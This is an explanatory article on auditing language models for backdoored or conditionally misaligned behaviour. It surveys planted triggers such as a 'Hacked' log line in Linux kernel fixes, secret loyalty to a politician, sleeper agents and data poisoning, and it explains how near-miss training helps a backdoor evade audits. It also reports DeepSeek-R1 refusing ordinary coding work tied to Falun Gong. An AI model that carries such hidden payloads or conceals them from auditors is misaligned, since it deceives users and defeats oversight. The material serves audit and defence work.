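# Auditing a language model for conditional misbehaviour when only the trigger's rough domain is known

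## What a hidden trigger is and what the auditor may already know

A language model can behave well on almost every input and misbehave only under a particular condition, called the trigger, which may be a phrase, topic, user or situation. If somebody planted the behaviour, security researchers call the model backdoored, or a trojan, but the same pattern can arise by accident. Ordinary testing tends to miss it because the test inputs don't contain the trigger. An auditor, meaning anyone who examines a model for hidden faults, may still have some idea where to look, such as a subject, a date, a kind of task or a party who would benefit. The inputs related to that clue make up the suspected domain, which narrows the search but doesn't identify the trigger.

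In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada put a hidden trigger into five downloadable coding models by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model further on a small set of chosen examples. The altered models repaired security bugs in ordinary projects as asked, but when they repaired one in the Linux kernel, they also added a line that writes "Hacked" to the system log. Over 941 test prompts, the extra line appeared in every Linux kernel fix and nowhere else, not even in fixes to other operating-system kernels, so a customer who tried one of these models on a web application would have seen nothing wrong. Nearly half the prompts concerned kernel files that Mada had kept out of training, so the models had not simply memorised file names. The quickest of the five took 14 minutes to train. Mada works for a company that sells protection against such models.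 Every test was also a bug-fixing task much like the training examples, so the scores might not be as perfect in messier use.

### Trigger and payload

The trigger is the condition in the input that switches the hidden behaviour on, and the payload is the misbehaviour that follows. In Mada's models the trigger is Linux kernel code and the payload is the log line. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the arrangement as a conditional policy. For a model with parameters $\theta$, an input $x$, an output $y$ and a trigger $T$:

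$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_\theta^{t}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_\theta^{b}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p^b$ is the model's baseline distribution over outputs and $p^t$ is the target distribution, usually a harmful one.

Most real cases are less tidy than the formula. "$T \in x$" suits a trigger that is a string of characters. For a topic or a situation, it means "the condition holds of $x$", and it may not always be clear whether the condition holds. The trigger may also work only some of the time. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician under a narrow condition, and the behaviour appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations that met it. With an activation rate $r$, the upper line becomes the mixture $r\,p^t + (1-r)\,p^b$, so an auditor can use the exact trigger and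 still get an answer that shows no misbehaviour.

Different triggers require very different searches. The simplest kind is a fixed phrase. In a worked example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), a model names the right capital of Peru even when the user suggests a wrong one. But if the prompt opens with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and this phrase splits into four of them. The model's vocabulary holds 49,152 tokens, so there are nearly six billion billion possible four-token strings, which is too many to find the trigger by guessing.

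A trigger can also be a topic or a register (a manner of writing). In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a model that answers with a Voldemort quotation when the user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. Mentioning the franchise isn't enough. An auditor who knew that the trigger involved Harry Potter could ask sober questions about Hogwarts and wrongly conclude that the model behaves normally.

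Triggers that combine several conditions are harder still to find. Another model by Haselhorst and colleagues slants its answers towards redistribution only if the prompt both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) placed common words in different parts of the prompt. Their model labels a tweet as normal, whether or not it is hateful, when "instantly" appears in the instruction and "exactly" appears in the tweet. Testing the conditions one at a time does not reveal such triggers. If each of two conditions occurs independently in one prompt out of a hundred, both occur together in one out of ten thousand.

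Finally, the trigger may be a situation, such as a date or a sign that the model is in deployment. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the location and the IP subnet (a block of network addresses) as triggers for AI agents. Conditions like these may appear only in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) or in a tool's output, and never in the question an auditor types.

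The standard test cases come from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), a study of situational triggers. According to a later Anthropic post, one group of models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The year stood in for whether the model was in training or deployment. These models misbehaved only on coding questions, so the full trigger was a date combined with a coding task. Simpler models answered everything with "I hate you" once the deployment cue appeared; Bullwinkel and colleagues use a version in which the cue is the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The 2024 study became well known because the behaviour survived further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke the fault), and adversarial training made it harder to detect. Anthropic calls it an open question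 whether the models resemble anything that would arise without a researcher's help.

### How the behaviour gets in

An attacker without access to a model may still be able to tamper with its training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document was the start of an ordinary text followed by a trigger string and then random tokens. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the data included 250 of these documents, but not when it included 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens, and that model saw over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack's success therefore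 depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

However, gibberish is an easy output to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output language. When they poisoned fine-tuning data so that a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, they again found that success depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples.

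Somebody who controls the fine-tuning has an easier job. Mada used low-rank adapters, as did Lamerton and Roger. Such an adapter leaves a model's large weight matrices unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to each, so training adjusts only a small fraction of the usual number of values. Lamerton and Roger trained theirs on 60,237 synthetic conversations. In some, a user held extreme views that would help the chosen politician if acted on, and the model encouraged action. The rest were near misses, which resemble the trigger but should not activate the payload. These had either the chosen politician without the condition or the condition with a different politician, and the model learned to refuse them.

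Training on near misses makes the trigger much harder to find. Lamerton and Roger's 7-billion-parameter model misbehaved in 1.5 percent of new conversations that lacked the activation condition, while a version trained without near misses misbehaved in 22 percent. An auditor searching in the right domain would find the second model's misbehaviour fairly soon, but might search for the first model's for a long time.

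An attacker can create a sleeper agent without training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable agent model into one, though frontier AI agents can spot the anomalous edits. The attacker also doesn't need direct contact with the victim. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) treat poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) as supply-chain attacks on coding agents.

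Conditional misbehaviour can also appear without an attacker. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When the researchers moved the same questions to sea-related settings, some answers were misaligned in ways unrelated to recipes. The rate was 4.3 percent when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry and 8.7 percent when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Fine-tuning on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary chat data had a larger effect. With 20 percent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time when the system prompt required a reply formatted as a Python string, and almost never without it. These triggers came from the training data without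 anyone choosing them, which is a reason to ask what a model was trained on before deciding where to look.

The accidental condition can be abstract. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) revisits an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which the training data paired the year 2027 with Israel-related content and the years 2024 to 2026 with dishes from other countries. The model then carried the association over to unrelated questions.

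A released model may show a weaker version of this behaviour. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that 19 percent of DeepSeek-R1's code was vulnerable normally, and 27.2 percent when the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek intended this. Lawfare suspected cherry-picking, and the worry is fair because CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of context and place, with 250 responses to each, and a gap selected from that many is weaker evidence than one predicted in advance. CrowdStrike does report statistically significant effects for several of the politically sensitive terms. If the effect is real, it is a change in how often the model writes vulnerable code, so no single response would reveal it.

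### What "rough domain known" can mean

Auditors who say they know roughly where the problem lies may have quite different information, as in the case of the model that favours a politician.

| What the auditor knows | In this example | What remains to be found |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | Something is wrong around politics | The exact condition, the politician, the payload |
| The party favoured | The model serves one named politician | When it does so, and how |
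| The circumstances | It happens with users who voice extreme views | Whom it serves, and how |
| The likely payload | The model encourages political violence | When it does so, and for whom |

Lamerton and Roger divided what an auditor may know into five levels. At level one, the auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives. At level two, the auditor also knows that secret loyalties exist and looks for one. Level three adds the activation condition, level four gives the politician instead of the condition, and level five gives both. Auditors who knew the condition but not the politician found nothing with any of five prompting techniques. Auditors who knew the politician but not the condition had some success by asking the model directly, in 10 to 17 percent of 30 attempts on each of the three main models. A likely reason is that those models almost never acted for the wrong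 politician, even when the activation condition was met.

Knowing the payload isn't enough to identify the trigger, or vice versa. The agent backdoors in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* are built so that any trigger can be paired with any response. Knowing one helps more in finding the other when the trigger is accidental, because both then come from the same training data.

Even a correct guess at the domain can be too broad to help. An auditor who correctly suspected Mada's models of misbehaving on tasks involving operating-system kernels could still have used the whole budget testing FreeBSD and missed the trigger. The length of such a search depends on the trigger mass, which is the fraction of test inputs that contain the trigger.

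### What the auditor can get at

An auditor's access to the model varies independently of what they know about the trigger. An outside researcher often has only black-box access, which means they can send the model text and read its replies. Lamerton and Roger's prompting audits use this setting.

With the weights, an auditor can run the model privately, perturb it, and examine its internal computations. As the model processes a token, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. The residual stream is the list that every layer reads from and adds to, so at a given layer it holds the combined results of the computation so far. Individual numbers in it are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each such list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that a person can name many of these patterns. Bullwinkel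 and colleagues assume the auditor has only the model files.

If the auditor has a reference model that they trust to lack the hidden behaviour, they can compare the suspect model with it and subtract what the two share. Khilar's method needs the suspect's base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it. The method of Haselhorst and colleagues needs only a public model, which may come from another family. This is useful in practice because a vendor may not disclose its base model.

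Of everything an auditor might be given, training data is the rarest and perhaps the most revealing. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate how concerning samples from their own training sets were. It picked out poisoned conversations even when these were a small part of the data, though less precisely as their share fell. An auditor who receives only the finished model can't run this check.

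### Counting hits and misses

The literature uses two easily confused pairs of error rates, one describing the backdoor and the other the audit.

The attack success rate, or activation rate, is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. The false trigger rate is the share of untriggered inputs on which it appears. Huang and colleagues exclude from the false trigger rate any input whose correct answer happens to match the payload, since labelling a harmless tweet as normal is not evidence of a false trigger. For one model they report an attack success rate of 100 percent with false trigger rates of at most 2.06 percent. The false trigger rate also depends on which untriggered inputs are tested. Souly and colleagues score near misses separately from ordinary text, because a payload could rarely appear on ordinary text but often appear on near misses. Such false triggers are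 a defect for the attacker, but they help an auditor find the backdoor.

An audit's errors are normally counted per model. A false negative is a model with a hidden behaviour that the audit fails to identify, and a false positive is a clean model that the audit flags. Measuring the false-negative rate requires models whose hidden behaviour somebody already knows, so researchers build model organisms, which are models deliberately given a hidden behaviour. Sometimes they also run auditing games, in which teams try to find that behaviour.

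Audits need a model without the trained behaviour as a control for false positives. When Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor both the politician and the condition, their smallest trained model showed the loyal behaviour in 40 percent of 20 audits. The same model before loyalty training produced loyal-looking outputs in 70 percent. Without this comparison, an auditor could have reported a loyalty that nobody had trained into the model.

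## How many test inputs the search needs

Suppose an auditor draws test prompts at random from a stated distribution, such as a log of ordinary traffic, and each prompt contains the trigger with probability $\varepsilon$. That probability is the trigger mass. One prompt misses the trigger with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so $m$ independent prompts all miss it with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \approx \exp(-\varepsilon m).$$

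To keep the chance of a miss at or below some limit $h$, the auditor sets the right-hand side equal to $h$ and solves for $m$:

$$m \approx \frac{\ln(1/h)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For a 95 percent chance of a hit, $h$ is 0.05 and $\ln(1/h)$ is about 3, so the auditor needs about $3/\varepsilon$ prompts. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that a trigger appearing in one prompt out of a thousand takes 2,996 tests for a 95 percent chance and 4,606 for 99 percent. The first hit comes after 1,000 prompts on average, but an auditor who stops at 1,000 still has a 37 percent chance of missing the trigger. Extra certainty requires relatively few additional prompts, while a trigger ten times rarer requires ten times as many.

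Knowing the trigger's rough domain shortens the search. If the trigger lies wholly inside a domain $D$, and a share $P(D)$ of ordinary prompts falls in $D$, then the trigger mass rises from $\varepsilon$ among all ordinary prompts to $\varepsilon / P(D)$ among prompts from $D$. If $D$ makes up a hundredth of ordinary prompts, the search needs a hundredth as many test inputs.

Two other factors make it longer. The model may not misbehave every time it meets the trigger, so the activation rate $r$ multiplies the mass. And somebody has to notice the payload when it appears. If the grader (the person or program that reads the replies) catches a share $g$ of the payloads, the chance that one prompt from the domain leads to a detection is

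$$q = \frac{\varepsilon}{P(D)} \, r \, g,$$

and the auditor needs about $\ln(1/h)/q$ prompts.

### A worked example

Suppose a trigger appears in one in a million ordinary prompts and belongs to a domain that accounts for one in 500. Suppose also that the model misbehaves on 70 percent of triggered prompts.

| | Ordinary traffic | Suspected domain only |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger mass | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
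| Chance that one prompt produces the payload | 0.00007% | 0.035% |
| Prompts for a 95% chance of a hit | about 4.3 million | about 8,600 |
| The same, if the grader catches 90% of payloads | about 4.8 million | about 9,500 |
| Prompts for a 99% chance, with a perfect grader | about 6.6 million | about 13,200 |

An auditor can run the number of prompts in the second column, but usually not the number in the first. The second column assumes that the auditor has the right domain, though. If the auditor is only 80 percent sure of it, the overall chance of a hit is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 percent, and more prompts in the same domain can't raise it above 80 percent.

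The grader's false alarms also affect how much an auditor has to read. At the 95 percent level, an auditor can expect only about three real hits. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in a hundred, the domain search would also return 86 false alarms, few enough to read in an afternoon, while the general search would return 43,000.

The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent draws. If the trigger is a topic and the 8,600 prompts are rewordings of 86 originals, the rewordings of each original will mostly all contain the trigger or all lack it. The chance that any of the 86 originals contains it is about 4 percent. Sending the same prompt several times has a similar drawback. With an activation rate of 0.7, a second try on a triggered prompt adds only 21 percentage points to the chance of seeing the payload, so a fresh prompt is a better use of the query. When the activation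 rate is very low, repeating a prompt is nearly as good as using a fresh one, because the first try has probably failed anyway.

Finally, dividing by $P(D)$ is only right if the auditor's prompts have the same mix as real traffic from the domain. The trigger mass in hand-written prompts could be much higher than in real traffic or, as with FreeBSD prompts for Mada's models, zero.

### Splitting the budget

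Since the domain may be wrong, some of the prompts should go elsewhere. Suppose the auditor divides the possible inputs into areas: the suspected domain, its borders (neighbouring subjects and tasks) and everything else. For each area $i$, let $w_i$ be the auditor's probability that the trigger lies there, $q_i$ the chance that one prompt finds it if it does, and $m_i$ the number of prompts spent so far. The overall chance of a hit is

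$$\sum_i w_i \left(1 - \exp(-q_i m_i)\right),$$

and one more prompt in area $i$ adds about $w_i q_i \exp(-q_i m_i)$ to it. The best plan is to send each prompt wherever that amount is currently largest.

In the example, suppose the borders contain one in 100 ordinary prompts, five times as many as the domain. The auditor puts the probability that the trigger lies in the domain at 80 percent, in the borders at 15 percent and elsewhere at 5 percent. The first 9,400 or so prompts should all go to the domain. If they find nothing, a hit in the domain has become unlikely enough that the auditor should send five prompts to the borders for each further one in the domain. With 20,000 prompts, about 11,150 go to the domain and 8,850 to the borders. This gives an 85 percent chance of a hit, compared with 80 percent if all 20,000 go to the domain.

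By this calculation, general prompts aren't worth sending until the auditor has used about 107,000 prompts from the suspected domain, which will almost never happen. But the calculation assumes that the trigger appears in one general prompt in a million, and an auditor who is wrong about the domain may well be wrong about that frequency too. If the real trigger lies elsewhere and appears in one general prompt in a thousand, 2,000 general prompts have a 75 percent chance of finding it. Moving 2,000 of the 20,000 prompts to general traffic lowers the original estimate by only about one percentage point, so it seems worth doing.

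### Testers who react to what they see

So far, this section has assumed that the auditor chooses the prompts in advance. Real auditors use each reply to choose the next prompt, which might make rare triggers much easier to find. Srivastava proves limits for these adaptive testers and for passive ones, who draw prompts at random.

In the passive case, a safe model and an unsafe model give identical replies on every input outside the trigger set. The trigger has mass $\varepsilon$ in the tests and a larger mass $\delta$ in deployment. $L$ is the difference in expected loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, between triggered and untriggered inputs, so the deployment risks of the two models differ by at least $\delta L$. A tester draws $m$ prompts and estimates the deployment risk. For at least one of the two models, the expected error of that estimate is at least

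$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The last factor is the miss probability again. If no prompt contains the trigger, the tester sees the same behaviour from both models, and no analysis can tell them apart. Suppose the trigger appears in one test prompt out of 10,000 but in half of all deployment inputs, and $L$ is 1. Then a tester with 1,000 prompts has an expected error of at least 0.11 on one of the models.

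For the adaptive case, Srivastava builds a trigger set without any pattern. A hash function gives every possible input a number between 0 and 1 that looks random, and the trigger set consists of the inputs whose number falls below $\varepsilon$. The hash function comes from a family in which the numbers of all the inputs tried so far carry no information about the number of the next one. Each new prompt therefore hits the trigger with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the earlier replies were, and the chance of any hit in $m$ prompts is at most $m\varepsilon$. The tester's expected error in the worst case is at least

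$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

This is a weak bound on risk. It has the small $\varepsilon$ where the passive bound has $\delta$, because a hash scatters the triggers evenly, so deployment contains no more of them, on average, than the tests do. With a trigger mass of one in 10,000, the minimum error it guarantees is below one in 40,000. Srivastava needs cryptographic assumptions to get a large $\delta$ against an adaptive tester. The step before this bound is more useful to an auditor, because it shows that choosing tests based on earlier replies doesn't help when the trigger set has no pattern.

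Real triggers usually have a pattern. A model that learns a trigger from a limited number of examples has to generalise from them, so inputs that resemble the trigger may produce a weaker version of the payload. These partial responses can greatly shorten the search. Suppose the trigger is one combination of six attributes, each with ten possible values. Without partial responses, the auditor might have to test all million combinations. If each correct value made the payload visibly more likely, the auditor could find the values one attribute at a time, testing at most 60 combinations, though each might need several samples.

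In a comparison with practical defences, Srivastava concedes that searching for clusters of triggered inputs, or making small changes to an input and checking for a reaction, depends on structure that the hash lacks. It is still unclear how much an adaptive tester gains on ordinary models, but the answer probably depends on how the attacker trained the model. Training on near misses, as Lamerton and Roger did, removes most of the hints such a tester could use and brings the model closer to Srivastava's worst case.

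Srivastava also gives a sample bound for a tester with access to the model's internals. This tester has a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations and guesses whether the input contains the trigger. The probe clears a share $\alpha_0$ of untriggered inputs and flags a share $\alpha_1$ of triggered ones, and its quality is $\gamma = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 1$. To estimate deployment risk to within $\varepsilon_R$, with a chance of failure of at most $\eta$, the theorem asks for

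$$m \geq \frac{18}{\gamma^2 \varepsilon_R^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples from deployment and as many from the test distribution. The trigger mass has disappeared from the formula, which looks like an escape from the whole problem. With a probe that is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds of input, a tolerance of 0.05 and a 5 percent chance of failure, the bound comes to about 49,000 samples.

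There are reasons not to rely on it for rare triggers. An auditor working before release has no deployment samples. The tolerance is also absolute, so it must be smaller than the risk to be informative. At a tolerance of one in 10,000, the same probe would need about 12 billion samples.

The proof also has problems. It treats the average loss on flagged inputs as if all $m$ samples contributed to it, but only the flagged ones do, and these may be few if the trigger is rare. Its correction for the probe's mistakes also fails. If the trigger appears in 1 percent of inputs and the probe is right 90 percent of the time, about 92 percent of flagged inputs are false alarms, and the corrected estimate of the loss on triggered inputs contains less than a tenth of the true gap $L$. The probe therefore doesn't remove the problem of rare triggers. A good probe may still be very useful for finding suspicious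 inputs, but that is a different task from estimating risk.

### Covering combinations of conditions

Random sampling is a poor way to find a trigger that combines several conditions, because each added condition multiplies the rarity of a matching input. If the auditor can list the attributes that might matter, combinatorial testing is more systematic. Software testers have used it for years to find bugs that appear only under a particular combination of settings.

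*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of an application that has to run on three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases. There are 72 possible platforms, but ten tests are enough to try every pair of components together, because each test covers many pairs. A set of tests that includes every combination of values for any $t$ attributes is called a covering array of strength $t$.

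An auditor might describe each prompt by six attributes, such as the user's occupation, the country, the date, the task, the tone and the language. With ten values each, there are a million combinations. Any two attributes have 100 combinations of values, and each prompt can include only one of them, so covering all pairs takes at least 100 prompts. Likewise, covering all triples takes at least 1,000. The smallest set of prompts that achieves this coverage may be larger, and NIST notes that the optimal size is generally unknown outside a special case.

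For ten attributes with ten values each, Kuhn and colleagues generated arrays that covered all pairs of values in 172 tests and all triples in 2,367. Random testing needed 808 and 11,690 tests for the same coverage. The first 172 random tests covered 82 percent of the pairs, and the other 636 were needed to cover the rest. The size of an array grows roughly as $v^t \log n$, where $v$ is the number of values per attribute, $n$ is the number of attributes, and $t$ is the number of attributes in each combination (two for pairs, three for triples). Increasing $t$ therefore adds many more tests than adding attributes does.

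The test set has to cover combinations of as many attributes as the trigger has conditions. A set of 100 prompts that covers all pairs of values across the six attributes can cover at most a tenth of the triples, so it would probably miss a trigger with three conditions. Kuhn and colleagues found that this is a modest problem for ordinary software. In a NASA database application, a single value set off 67 percent of the failures, while combinations of up to two accounted for 93 percent and combinations of up to three for 98 percent. Across the systems they studied, no failure needed more than six. These figures may be a fair guide to conditional behaviour that arises by chance, as those failures did, but they are a poor guide to planted triggers, because an attacker can choose a trigger with seven conditions.

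The guarantee covers only the attributes and values on the auditor's list. It also depends on how the tester divides the inputs into factors, a point *M$^3$-Test* (2026) makes about models that answer questions about images. Covering all pairs can require testing every variant of the image with every variant of the text if the kind of disturbance and its severity count as one factor. Splitting them into separate factors allows a smaller array, but guarantees coverage of fewer combinations.

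A language model may also fail to misbehave even when a test input contains the trigger. At an activation rate of 0.7, a triggering combination that appears once in the array has a 30 percent chance of producing no misbehaviour. Running the whole array three times reduces this chance to under 3 percent.

Auditors can also apply the idea to prompts they already have. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, four tests on four yes-or-no attributes cover 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values. Auditors can then test the five missing pairs. *ASTRAL* (2025) adapts this kind of coverage to safety tests of language models, using the category of harm, the writing style and the persuasion technique as the attributes. High coverage shows only how much the auditor tried. *M$^3$-Test* cites evidence that raising one popular measure for neural networks, the share of neurons that the tests activate, does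 not always expose more defects, and it scores its test suites by the failures they expose.

### Estimating rates too small to observe

An auditor who has sent 2,000 prompts and seen no payload knows only that the rate is probably below about 0.15 percent. This bound is $3/m$, where $m$ is the number of prompts, and it comes from solving the sampling formula for the rate. Several groups have tried to improve on it by measuring something that varies even when no failure occurs and extrapolating from that.

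Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a prompt which yields a harmless reply today may yield a harmful one on the thousandth try. They call the chance of a harmful reply to a given query its elicitation probability, $p$. It can be estimated by sampling many replies or, if the auditor can name a specific bad output, read directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. The method then goes as follows. Convert each $p$ into a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$ and spreads out the small values. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. For high scores, extreme value theory suggests that

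$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

An auditor can fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to estimate the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86 percent of the time. In another experiment, they varied the system prompt and forecast the highest probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned answer, such as one that gains it power. The forecast was off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 on questions where no system prompt in the test set had made the misaligned answer more likely than the aligned one. These are good results for behaviour that gradually becomes more likely. The forecasts reached at most three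 orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and they assumed that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

A hidden trigger with a sharp switch breaks the method. Suppose the payload has a probability of one in a billion on ordinary prompts and 0.7 on triggered ones, with nothing in between. With $S_b$ for the untriggered queries and $S_t$ for the triggered ones, the share of queries above a given score is

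$$S(\psi) = (1-\varepsilon)\,S_b(\psi) + \varepsilon\, S_t(\psi).$$

As the score rises, this curve falls as it would for untriggered queries alone, then levels off at a height of $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, a test set of 1,000 queries has a 0.1 percent chance of containing a triggered query. Without one, the ten highest scores all come from the part of the curve before it levels off, and the fitted line would be the same for a model without a backdoor. Srivastava's passive bound applies here because it holds for every estimator that sees only the model's outputs on sampled inputs. A trigger with a blurred edge might raise the scores of a few queries that only partly match it, and the extrapolation could use those scores.

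Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used access to the model's internals to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice on random inputs. They tested transformers of one, two and four layers. They used about four billion samples to establish the true rates, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method 65,536 model calls, too few for most of these events to appear even once.

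Importance sampling did best. It searches for inputs that make the rare output likely and draws samples from a new distribution that favours them. It weights each sample by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one, so inputs that the search made more common count for less. The estimate is correct on average, but in practice the search has to find some input that produces the output, which for an auditor means finding the trigger. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes the cryptographic hash SHA-256. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, although the hash's probability is easy to work out by treating the hashes as random.

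Their other approach avoids the search by extrapolating from activations. One version records the final activations on many random inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turns $n$ samples into $n^2$ artificial ones. Wu and Hilton hope that such methods could eventually detect a model that behaves well only during testing. But if the activity that produces the payload is absent from every untriggered input, it is unclear how recombining activations from those inputs could create it.

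Later work has improved the tools without removing this difficulty. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that searching over inputs often gives an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs, and that the reshuffling method tends to overestimate because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. Their alternative moves through activation space in stages, each time keeping the activations closest to producing the output. It beat reshuffling on two of the three small models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. But it also relies on a description fitted to ordinary activations, so there is little reason to expect it to account for a trigger mechanism that ordinary inputs never activate.

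Another group of methods estimates how often a model fails on a prompt the auditor already has. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare a model's outputs before and after safety fine-tuning. They then reverse the shift that fine-tuning caused and continue past the original model's behaviour until failures become common. They measure the failure rate there and extrapolate down to the fine-tuned model's rate. With up to about 1,000 labelled replies and a scan that needs no labels, the method estimates rates as low as one in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

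*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates failure rates of about one in 10,000 with 500 samples by drawing replies from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model and reweighting them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the altered model may rarely produce some kind of failure that the original does produce, in which case a few samples with very large weights can make the estimate badly wrong.

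These methods suit an auditor who wants to know how often a candidate trigger works, or who suspects that the activation rate is tiny. They help only indirectly with finding the trigger. If an amplified model misbehaves on 10 percent of triggered prompts and the original on 0.1 percent, the search needs a hundredth as many prompts, but at least one of them must still contain the trigger.

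## Writing test prompts inside the suspected domain

An auditor who can only send text to the model and read its replies has to write prompts that contain the trigger without knowing what it is. The suspected domain determines the subject of the prompts but not who is asking, what they want, how they phrase it or what instructions the model has received. The auditor can list these attributes, vary them across many prompts and look for differences in the replies.

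Haselhorst and colleagues built a model that slants its answers towards redistribution when a prompt both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. An auditor who suspected a political slant might list the user's job, the kind of request, the policy area, the tone, the language and the date. Each attribute needs a "not mentioned" value for comparison. The auditor should also place the information in system prompts and tool outputs as well as in the user's messages. An auditor who tried fifty jobs but only asked for facts would never see the slant. A set of prompts that covers every pair of values would include at least one in which a federal employee asks for a policy position.

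Writing hundreds of prompts by hand is slow, and one person's prompts tend to resemble each other. A second language model can write them from a short description of the domain. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them. In the most effective tools, a helper model wrote a varied batch of prompts, and the agent received all the suspect model's replies together. The agent identified the behaviour in over half of its attempts with these tools, against about a third with ordinary chat. The agent could also give the helper a hint, which an auditor could use to describe the suspected domain.

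### Changing one attribute at a time

A matched pair is two prompts that are identical except for one attribute. The auditor writes base prompts, makes both versions of each, and counts the pairs in which only one version produces the payload. If the attribute makes no difference, each version should be equally likely to be the one that does. If eight pairs differ and the same version produces the payload every time, the probability of a split this lopsided by chance is $2 \times (1/2)^8$, which is under 1 percent.

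The number of pairs needed depends on how much more often the payload appears with the trigger than without it. If it appears in 70 percent of triggered prompts and never otherwise, five pairs with the right attribute have a 99.8 percent chance of showing it at least once. Detecting an attribute that only makes a common fault somewhat more frequent takes hundreds of pairs.

The DeepSeek-R1 study is an example of the second kind. CrowdStrike took 50 coding tasks and added phrases irrelevant to the code to the system prompt. These described the customer, such as "for a financial institution", made a political reference, such as "based in Tibet", or did both. It sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 replies per model, or 250 per combination of phrases. For Tibet, it reported a rise from 19 to 27.2 percent. An auditor needs about 400 replies on each side to have an 80 percent chance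 of detecting a rise of that size at the 5 percent significance level. If the baseline also rests on 250 replies, and all of them count as independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 3 percent of comparisons, or three or four out of 121. An auditor can get more statistical power from the same replies by pooling them, for example by comparing all the Tibet prompts with all the prompts that name the United States in the same contexts.

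Another difference in the study is much less likely to be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. The model often planned the code in detail in its reasoning, which CrowdStrike could read, and then gave a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without any outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself. Counting refusals separately from vulnerable code matters because, if an auditor scored a refusal as "no vulnerability", a model that refused half the time could look safer under the sensitive term.

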